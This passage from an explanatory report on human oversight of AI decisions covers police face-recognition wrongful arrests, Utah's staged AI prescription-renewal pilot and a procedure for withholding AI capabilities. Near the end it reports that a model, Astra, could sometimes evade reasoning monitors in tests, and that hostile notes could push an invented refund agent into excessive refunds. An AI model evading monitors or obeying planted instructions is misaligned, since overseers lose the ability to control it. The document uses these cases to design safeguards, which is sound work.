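A face recognition program compares a picture, often from a security camera, with a database such as police mug shots, and returns the most similar faces. It analyses information but does not recommend an arrest. The findings of Onnasch's team would suggest that officers are therefore fairly well placed to use their own judgment.

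Official policies also tell police to treat face search results as advice. For example, St. Louis warns officers that results are "nonscientific" and must not be the sole basis for any decision. But the Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) found that many departments did not follow such rules. Of 40 departments that shared records of cases leading to arrests, 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

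The Post counted departments, not arrests, so its figures don't measure how often officers skip corroboration. Departments that keep detailed records and share them may also be more careful than most. An arrest without corroboration isn't necessarily a mistake, since one of four people arrested this way in Florence, Kentucky, pleaded guilty to theft. But the Post identified eight people whom police wrongly arrested after a face search, seven of them Black. In federal tests in 2019, some face recognition programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

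Christopher Gatlin was one of the eight. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. After months without progress, a detective uploaded a blurry image of one attacker, whose hood and surgical mask hid part of his face, to a face recognition program. The program needs high-quality images, according to its manual. It returned several possible matches, including Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the place.

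The guard had a brain injury and told police he remembered very little. When detectives showed him six photographs, he first pointed to another man. A detective encouraged him to picture the two likeliest men in a stocking cap, and he then chose Gatlin. His statement was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later ruled that prosecutors couldn't use the identification, and they dropped the charges in March 2024.

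When people pass on a system's advice, they may also fail to say that it came from a system. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail after police suspected her of bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on a mailing list for investigators ran a face search and sent her name to the bank. The bank's investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Because the computer's guess reached them as a person's identification, a policy on face searches would not have prompted them to check it.

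### Why a line-up does not corroborate a match

Officers often test a face search match by showing a witness the person's photograph along with photographs of people who are not suspects. The search has already affected the result of this test, so it is not independent evidence.

If police suspect a man because he used a stolen bank card, a witness who picks him from a line-up adds new evidence, because there is no particular reason an innocent suspect would look more like the thief than anyone else in it. But if police suspect him because a program searched 250,000 photographs for the face most like the thief's, he will probably look like the thief even if he is innocent. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that witnesses will of course pick such a person.

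The following invented figures show how much this matters. Police hold 200 line-ups for each method of finding a suspect, and half the suspects are guilty.

| How police found the suspect | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen card | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 86% |
| A face search | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 55% |

Before the line-up, each suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty. A witness's choice raises this to 86% for the suspects with stolen cards, but only to 55% for those from the face search. Witnesses recognise guilty people equally well in both groups, but the face-search line-ups are less informative because the innocent suspects in them look more like the criminals.

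An officer who compares the two photographs has the same difficulty, and so did a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan. She picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of search results as the man in a video of a watch theft. Williams was not the thief, but Detroit police arrested him in January 2020, partly because of her finding. The state says it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads, so the examiner's office and the detectives each seem to have relied on the other to catch mistakes.

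Evidence is independent if a mistaken face match would not make it more likely to point to the same person. Fingerprints, phone location records and stolen goods found at someone's home usually meet this test, but further face comparisons do not. Independent evidence can also catch errors unrelated to the software. In Miami, a program correctly identified Jason Vernau in bank footage, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He had been cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud, and his bank records would have shown this.

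### Detroit's rule and the arrests since

In June 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to change its rules. Its officers must now find independent evidence before they seek an arrest warrant for someone identified by face recognition. According to Yu and Wessler, a match and a photo line-up are no longer enough. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology.

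The Detroit rule is more specific than a policy that calls a match a lead. Such a policy does little to prevent an arrest like Gatlin's, because an officer can sincerely believe that a witness's choice has made the match more than a lead. Under the Detroit rule, a supervisor or judge can check the warrant request for a particular item, such as a fingerprint, and refuse the request if it is missing. That makes the rule more like a gate, as long as the request discloses the face search. In Kimberlee Williams's case, police did not tell the court about the search.

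Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of a false match. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Robert Williams and wants tighter limits on police face searches. At least seven of the arrests followed a line-up tainted by a match. Five came after the settlement, the latest in Orlando in August 2025. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

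Detroit police made three of the 14 arrests, all before the settlement. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small and cases can take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, and her case became the fourteenth on the list only about five years later. The list also leaves out cases that never became public and guilty people whom police found through face searches, so it can't be used to measure how accurate the technology is in practice.

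### Two people under the EU's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a different check for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by features such as their faces, typically at a distance and without their involvement. Nobody using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

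The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes can put people in jail. The EU has also postponed the requirement, along with other duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027.

A second reviewer helps most when the two make unrelated mistakes. If each accepted 3 in 10 false matches for unrelated reasons, both would accept the same false match only 9 times in 100. But if both accept the same 3 in 10 because those faces look alike, the second reviewer catches none of them. Requiring the two to review "separately" should at least stop the second from simply agreeing with the first, but it does not require either of them to look at anything except the faces.

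Article 26(10) comes closer to requiring corroboration. When police search recorded footage, it forbids them to rely solely on the system's output for a decision that harms someone's legal position. Its effect depends largely on how courts read "solely". If they count a witness's choice from a line-up as additional evidence, the rule would have the same weakness as the American policies.

### Occasional errors and long routine use

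The medical trials show fairly well what can happen when a professional is given a wrong suggestion in a session of about an hour. Many follow it, even after training, and the effect is large enough to matter. But the participants worked on written or simulated cases, so their mistakes could not harm a patient. In the trials with planted errors, between 30% and 50% of the test suggestions were wrong.

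A physician who uses an AI system for 20 patients a day will see an error about once every two working weeks if the system is wrong in one case out of 200. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research and quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely makes mistakes, and then miss the few it does make. This is plausible, and testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to reject a dangerous command as a single session went on. But AHRQ has not measured the effect in clinics.

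Long use could also have the opposite effect, because a physician might learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong. She would have to find out what happened to her patients and draw the right conclusion. In the *Doctors vs. Algorithms* experiments, physicians had difficulty learning from results that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The experiments simplified clinical work to deciding whether to give a treatment, so they don't show how well physicians learn over months with real patients.

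The police cases come from years of real use with serious consequences, and they show that a written policy did not stop officers from treating a match as proof. But they, too, leave open whether an officer's hundredth search is more or less careful than the first, because the Post's figures do not follow individual officers over time. An employer could measure this by mixing cases with known answers into ordinary work and comparing how many errors the same people catch in their first month and after a year.

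## Utah's prescription renewals: giving an AI authority in stages

In Utah, physicians check every prescription renewal that an AI system recommends, and the state plans to drop most of these checks if the system does well. Utah and Doctronic, the company that built the system, announced the pilot on 6 January 2026.

Utah's contract with Doctronic is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, all parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. A 2024 law lets the office suspend certain state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company followed the contract.

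### What the system may renew

The contract lists 192 drugs, including lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and several contraceptives. The system may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan, or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The list also leaves out injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

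The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, says the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This seems overstated, because the list includes metformin and the diuretic chlorthalidone. The same memo mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and proposes blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone.

A renewal works as follows:

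1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over.
3. The system asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
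4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends renewal. It must pass the patient to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing complications.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Like the software California's insurers use, Utah's system can approve a request, but a person handles the doubtful ones. A wrong approval is more dangerous in Utah's case, because it can keep a patient on a drug that is harming them. Referring doubtful cases to a physician reduces that risk only if the system identifies them.

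### Who is liable

Utah waived some of its own enforcement powers but not patients' right to sue. The contract makes Doctronic fully responsible for operating and monitoring the system. The state also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if they relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient.

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But in its terms of service, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, the cap would almost always be $200.

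The May memo proposed removing the malpractice clause and not applying the cap to renewals in the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, lists an update to the terms to clarify liability but doesn't give the new wording.

### Three stages of review

| Phase | Which renewals physicians review | When they review them |
|---|---|---|
| One | All renewals for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
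| Two | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The system's output is advisory in phase one but becomes a consequential action in phase two, because the patient may already be taking the drug when a physician first looks at the case.

Accounts of the first threshold conflict. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract sets the threshold at the first 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gives the same figure. The drug list has nine classes, so a per-class threshold would require 2,250 reviews. The state can amend the plan in writing and may have adopted this stricter threshold, but no such amendment seems to be public.

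Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that physicians will review only a 10% sample of cases in phase two, but the contract requires them to review every case. The difference matters because phase two is when the system first acts without prior approval.

The contract requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system but sets no score the system must reach to advance. Utah was more specific in a later contract with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason the patient should not have the drug.

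### Results from the first five months

The results published in May cover a small number of cases. The system recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals.

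For every 1,000 requests, this means about 720 recommendations. The first physician would accept 655 and question 65, and the second would accept about 43 of those 65. The 97% is a lenient measure because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send the second physician some of the 655 that the first had accepted. Doctronic's system would meet Nolla Health's 95% standard using the 97% figure, but not using the first physician's reviews alone.

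The system passed the other 280 requests to a physician, who would consider about 193 of these referrals appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the information the system had gathered. If the system had failed to ask about a rash, they might have had no reason to question the renewal. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

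Doctronic and the state have also cited an agreement rate of 99.2%, but this comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, not from renewals. In that study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that critics objected that the finding was not peer-reviewed.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risk. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that someone might exploit, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

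### The medical board's call for a suspension

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who miss this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did not answer the board's objection to letting the system renew prescriptions alone. For the later phases, they could promise only that the system would first have to be shown to be consistently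 safe.

The board's criticism led to changes. The May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For apixaban and two other drugs that reduce clotting, it proposed that the system ask before each renewal about bleeding, recent declines in health such as new neurological symptoms, and planned procedures. Any patient who gave a worrying answer would go to a physician. The state later reported in slides that it had removed one drug and clarified the process for certain others, and Fierce Healthcare puts the total at 191 drugs on the list. The state and the board have also set up a joint working group.

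In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but the pilot was still in phase one in August. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described physicians as still approving every renewal, although it relied on results from May. The contract was due to expire in October unless the state extended it by up to a year, and it is unclear whether the state did so. No reports of a suspension or a move to phase two seem to have appeared by December.

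Utah has allowed other systems to do more. It announced three pilots on 5 October, including one for renewals, like Doctronic's, and one from Nolla Health for first-time prescriptions. In both, physicians initially review every prescription before it takes effect.

### What 250 reviews without a serious error can show

Suppose physicians review one renewal for each of 250 patients and find no serious errors. If the system makes serious errors at a rate *p*, and the reviews are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. At any higher rate, the reviews would probably have found at least one serious error.

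Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives a quick estimate of the bound, and 3/250 is also 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. The true number could be zero, but 250 reviews are too few to rule out 1,200.

| Reviews with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
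| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The second row shows the evidence Doctronic would have if reviewers found no serious errors in phases one and two. A single serious error in the first 250 reviews would raise the bound from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

These are also averages across all the drugs. Five of the 192 drugs reduce clotting, and a wrong renewal of one of them could contribute to a severe bleed. If patients requested every drug equally often, only about seven of the 250 reviews would involve one of these five. Seven reviews without an error would leave an upper bound of 35% on the error rate for that group. This is a good reason to require 250 reviews in each class, although even 250 reviews without an error would leave an upper bound of 1.2% for drugs that reduce clotting.

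The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, the upper bound after 250 reviews would double to 2.4%. To measure how many errors physicians miss, Doctronic could add test cases with known errors to the queue, as long as no test prescription could reach a pharmacy.

### Harms the reviews could miss

A physician can judge whether a renewal looks reasonable, but some harms appear only weeks later. The contract requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it learns of, but if a patient bleeds and goes to a hospital that doesn't know about the pilot, Doctronic may never find out. Matching renewals with later hospital admissions would be a better way to find these cases.

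The patients may change too. The office admits that it doesn't know how people who choose the service differ from other patients. The first 250 might be unusually healthy or comfortable with technology, while later ones might be older and take more drugs. A patient's health can also change between renewals. Someone whose kidneys were healthy in January might develop kidney disease by July and, not knowing it, give the same answers.

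The system itself may also change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found some of its referrals overly cautious. That could spare physicians up to 87 unnecessary reviews per 1,000 requests. But if the system also approved a tenth of the 193 cases it had rightly referred, about 19 patients would miss a review they needed. This would not appear in the earlier results, which came from the more cautious version. The contract does not require a new round of reviews when the model changes.

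### The FDA's test for decision support

Under US law, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support explains how the agency interprets this condition.

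In phase one, a physician could review the basis for each renewal if Doctronic showed them the patient's answers, the prescription record and the guideline the system applied, not just a recommendation to renew. In phase two, no physician reviews the basis until after the prescription has gone out, and in phase three usually no physician reviews it at all. The same software could therefore look like decision support in phase one but not in phase three. Even in phase one, the comparison to decision support is imperfect because the system also deals directly with patients.

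Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In January, the FDA said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told KUER that neither the federal nor the state checks that protect consumers were in use (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). Utah did replace some of its usual rules with a contract, which makes the contract's quality and enforcement more important.

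### The case for and against automatic renewals

Supporters mainly argue that patients need easier access to their medicines. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to a survey the office cites, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting could be worse off than someone whose renewal gets an imperfect check.

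The office cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year nationwide are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug. Automatic renewals would help much more with refills than with affordability.

The office also points out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never seen. This is a fair comparison, but the office concedes that a patient's long-term record matters most in chronic disease, which Doctronic's system deals with. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or book a free telehealth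 visit, though patients could decline both.

Critics argue that a renewal may be a clinician's chance to notice a problem. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Aaron gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, which could be a side effect or something unrelated. The system can ask about symptoms, but it cannot examine anyone. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the system, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril.

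The American College of Physicians adds that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that the system is safe to use independently. Requiring physicians' approval helps measure the system's performance, but it also lets physicians catch mistakes that could otherwise reach patients.

Oskowitz told Politico that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the pilot has produced no evidence for this. It doesn't compare the system's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way. Without that comparison, high agreement between the system and physicians could mean that the system is careful or that both approve renewals too easily.

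### When the system should go back to advice only

The state can end the pilot at any time and amend its terms, but the contract does not name any event that would return the system from phase two or three to phase one. Before phase two begins, the state should decide which events would do this, because by then the company will have customers who expect immediate renewals.

Physicians should have to approve renewals again if a patient suffers a serious injury that the system's questions should have prevented, or if the system renews a controlled drug or fails to refer a patient who met one of the contract's conditions for referral. One such case should be enough, and the requirement should last until investigators know how far the fault extends. A changed model should also go back to phase one, unless the change plainly cannot affect its decisions. If Surescripts were unavailable, physicians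 would need to approve renewals only until the records came back.

The restriction could often cover only the affected drugs. If the system missed signs of bleeding in a patient on apixaban, physicians could take over renewals of drugs that reduce clotting while the system continued to renew allergy tablets. OpenAI restored its models' tools one workload at a time for a similar reason. But if the system matched a prescription to the wrong patient, the fault could affect every drug, so physicians should review all renewals.

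Phase three may detect problems slowly. Suppose the system handled 2,000 renewals in a month, 1% of them contained a serious error, and physicians sampled 5% of all renewals. The sample of 100 would miss all 20 errors more than a third of the time. The state should also use reports from pharmacists, hospitals and patients, and it could sample riskier drugs more heavily.

Doctronic would also need enough physicians to take over. At five minutes each, reviewing 100 renewals a month takes about 8 hours, and reviewing all 2,000 takes about 167. If the company kept only enough physicians for the sample, returning to phase one would create a backlog, and patients might run out of medicine while they waited.

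Utah already has a partial remedy for that. Its pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval if the patient is currently taking the drug and it is on file at the pharmacy. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Pharmacists should not give one automatically if the drug was restricted because it may be harming the patient, but for most drugs on the list a refill would give a physician time to review the case.

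## How to decide which capabilities to withhold

Utah is not alone in needing to plan a return to advice only before something goes wrong. Any operator can make most of that decision beforehand, in seven steps:

1. List what the system can do and what each capability depends on.
2. For each capability, ask how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would reach and how soon somebody would notice.
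3. Identify which evidence no longer holds.
4. Withhold whatever relied on that evidence.
5. Choose the safe state.
6. Enforce the line outside the model.
7. Write down what would justify restoring each capability.

The procedure relies on two old principles of computer security, least privilege and fail-safe defaults. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that least privilege limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to investigate afterwards. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Somebody soon complains if a programmer forgets to grant a permission, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed in a system that allows everything no rule forbids.

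An operator who follows both principles starts with an empty list of permissions and adds what the job needs. If the operator instead started with full access and removed whatever looked dangerous, the system could use any tool added later until somebody blocked it, even if the initial list was the same.

### Listing capabilities and dependencies

The health agency's bulletin system reads hospital records, counts cases, drafts a bulletin and posts it. It may also be able to do these things indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user called O'Hara could open a file. O'Hara may have no access now but be able to change the list of people who do, or the list of people who can change that list. Similarly, the bulletin system might not have the website password but be able to edit a script that updates the website every night.

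*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve somebody else's access to it. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be risky together. The bulletin system needs to read records. Letting it also send calendar invitations to outside addresses may seem trivial, but it could then put a patient's name in an invitation. The agency should check every way information from the records could get out.

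Withholding a capability can also disable a safeguard that depends on it. For example, if the gate that checks the bulletin's figures uses the system's own database account, closing that account disables the gate.

### Four questions about harm

| Capability | How severe? | Can anyone undo it? | How many people? | How soon would somebody notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Serious if a record leaves the agency | No | Possibly every patient | Perhaps never |
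| Counting cases | Minor until someone uses the total | Yes, by recounting | Few at first | When someone compares sources |
| Drafting | Minor inside the agency | Yes | The reviewer | At review, if the reviewer looks |
| Posting | Serious if people act on a false warning | Only partly | The public | Probably within days |

Reading does badly on these questions because it can lead to a leak, as with coding agents. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) also warns against assuming that read-only operations are low-risk.

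People often overestimate how much they can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. A posted bulletin fails the third condition as soon as an outsider reads it. Restoring an old copy can also do damage. If the agency restores Monday's web page, it may erase a correction that a colleague added on Tuesday.

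Reasonable people will classify some actions differently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Because Sufi also worked on the draft, the review doesn't show which ratings were right. Operators should still record the reasons for each rating as well as the rating itself. Waghmare and Sufi put any action they do not recognise in the strictest class, which is a sensible fail-safe default.

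### Finding what evidence no longer holds

Suppose the agency lets the system post bulletins automatically because staff checked its drafts in the spring and found few errors. If the supplier replaces the model in June, that check no longer supports automatic posting, even if nobody has seen a mistake since. But a test showing that the agency's network blocks outside connections is still valid, because it didn't depend on the model.

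*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes tracking this by listing the components each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, while a small change to a minor one has no effect. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs retesting after any change larger than a patch. Srivastava acknowledges that this method can miss a large change made up of many small patches.

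R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is a preprint by an independent researcher, who says nobody has validated it. It lists seven hypotheses for future studies, and its main example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. It is therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence that such a procedure prevents harm.

It offers five decisions, which it calls dispositions:

- Deploy: the system keeps posting within stated limits until its authorisation expires.
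- Restrict: the system operates only under explicit conditions, such as drafting routine bulletins for the next 30 days.
- Escalate: the person who found the problem refers it to someone with more authority, such as the chief medical officer. Meanwhile the system gets no new permissions.
- Remediate: the agency fixes the fault and has somebody independent retest the system before extending its use.
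- Stop: the agency withdraws the whole system or one capability.

In June, the agency could stop automatic posting and let the system keep drafting under a restriction. It would need a stronger response if it had found actual errors. Software by He and Yu makes a similar distinction when it checks whether an agent may act. It defers the action and requests evidence if any is missing, but refuses the action if the evidence shows that a required condition is false. Their example is switching to a backup database, which requires proof that the backup is current and that the old database can no longer accept changes. Repeated proof that the backup is current does not remove the need to prove the other condition.

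### What blocking publication is worth

R-BED also gives a formula for the average loss from failures:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity given both

In this invented example, the agency's system drafts 1,000 bulletins a year, and 2% are seriously wrong. Half of the wrong bulletins that reach the public cause harm, and each harm costs £100,000. If the system publishes automatically, the expected loss per bulletin is 0.02 × 0.5 × £100,000, or £1,000, which comes to £1 million a year.

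The agency then blocks automatic publication and has staff review every draft. The result depends on how many of the wrong ones they catch.

| Arrangement | Wrong bulletins published | Harms | Cost of harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic publication | 20 | 10 | £1,000,000 |
| Review that catches 80% | 4 | 2 | £200,000 |
| Review that catches 30% | 14 | 7 | £700,000 |
| Staff write every bulletin, and 1% are wrong | 10 | 5 | £500,000 |

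In the formula, review changes only the chance that a wrong draft causes harm, which falls from 50% to 10% with good reviewers or to 35% with poor ones.

The agency also needs to know its error rate without the system, as the last row shows. If staff make serious errors in 1% of the bulletins they write themselves, AI drafts are safer only when reviewers catch more than half of the wrong drafts. Catch rates varied widely in the experiments on automation bias, so the agency should measure its own reviewers' rate by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. R-BED counts human review as a safeguard only after a test of this kind.

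Publishing 5% of the bulletins automatically and holding back the rest would cut the expected loss to £50,000, but each published bulletin would be as dangerous as before. R-BED treats a limit like this as a restriction on scale. When the potential harm is severe or irreversible and the evidence is incomplete, R-BED also requires a tested control, outside the model, that stops the harm from reaching people.

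An average doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in a short period. The 20 wrong bulletins could all come from one faulty query during an epidemic, and a reviewer who misses the fault once may miss it 20 times. R-BED therefore asks operators to consider a severe but plausible scenario separately. The formula also leaves out harm from correct bulletins, such as one that reveals an HIV case in a small village.

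### Why blocking publication does not protect the records

Blocking publication leaves the system's access to patients' records unchanged. If the model runs on an outside supplier's computers, the agency discloses every record it sends to the model. A model running on the agency's own computers could still put a patient's details in a web search or a log file. A reviewer who checks only the finished bulletin would not detect either problem.

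To protect the records, the agency can close the model's database account and have a fixed query program supply the totals:

1. The model chooses a week, a region and an illness from fixed lists.
2. The program, which contains no language model, runs a query that staff wrote in advance, using its own database account.
3. It removes small counts, rounds the others and returns a table.

The model can query influenza cases in the north for the first week of October, but it has no way to look up a particular patient. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of arrangement a protected subsystem, in which only the subsystem's own programs can reach the data and other programs must go through designated entry points. One use they mention is allowing access to statistical totals but not individual records.

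The protection would be much weaker if the model could write its own queries. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally reads data, may do more than read. Because of differencing, the agency also has to limit which tables the model can combine. It also has to delete any records left in old conversations, logs or the system's memory.

Under this arrangement, the model can no longer read doctors' notes, so it may miss an unusual symptom that the table has no field for. An authorised analyst could check the notes for such symptoms without giving the model access.

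### Choosing the safe state and enforcing the line

During an epidemic, publishing nothing could leave people without a warning they need. The agency could instead have ordinary software post the latest totals on a standard page, without any text from the model. This would give people current figures with little explanation.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can use in an emergency but outsiders can't use to get in. Similarly, the bulletin system could be allowed to mark a published figure as under review but not to publish a new one, much as a reduce-only state in trading lets a trader shrink a position but not increase it.

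*Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, from SE-ML's catalogue of engineering practices, recommends circuit breakers, which stop calls to a model when its error rate passes a threshold. They can trigger the switch to the standard page only if something outside the model counts errors.

Withholding the website password is the most reliable way to stop the model from posting, as long as the model has no other access to the site. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential the operator never issued, however capable it becomes.

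Commercial products may not provide this kind of control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found almost no deterministic enforcement, in which fixed rules decide whether an action goes ahead. The agency should test the restriction by trying to make the system post and checking that the website rejects the post. With R-BED's invented refund agent, for example, hostile notes could still lead the model to request excessive refunds after the fix, but a separate check on the server blocked all 60 test attempts.

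A monitor that reads the model's reasoning is less independent, because the model writes that reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. These tests do not show that Astra would normally try to evade monitors, and OpenAI also found that it respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor did.

### Setting the conditions for restoration

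Before anyone is under pressure to restore automatic posting, the agency should decide how much evidence it would need to do so. In the example, review that catches 80% of wrong bulletins leaves £200,000 of harm a year. Automatic posting would do equally well only if the system's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. To show this with 95% confidence, the agency would need about 750 bulletins in a row without a serious error, which is nine months' output.

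The agency could collect evidence faster by running the repaired system on records from past weeks and comparing the results with figures staff have already checked. But those weeks may not include anything like the next outbreak, so the agency might restore routine bulletins first and keep reviewing warnings. For severe or irreversible harms, R-BED also requires someone outside the team that made a fix to verify it.

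### When the advice is the hazard

Letting a system advise but not act works only if someone can check the advice before it does harm. If a chatbot on the agency's website told a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, the parent might follow the advice immediately. Even though the chatbot only gives advice, the agency should treat its answer like a consequential action and check it before the parent sees it.

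Human review doesn't help when the person reading the advice intends to do harm. If a model tells someone how to break into a hospital's computers, that person can follow the instructions even if the model has no tools. The developer has to withhold the advice, limit who can get it, or provide it only from a weaker model, all of which AI companies did in 2026.

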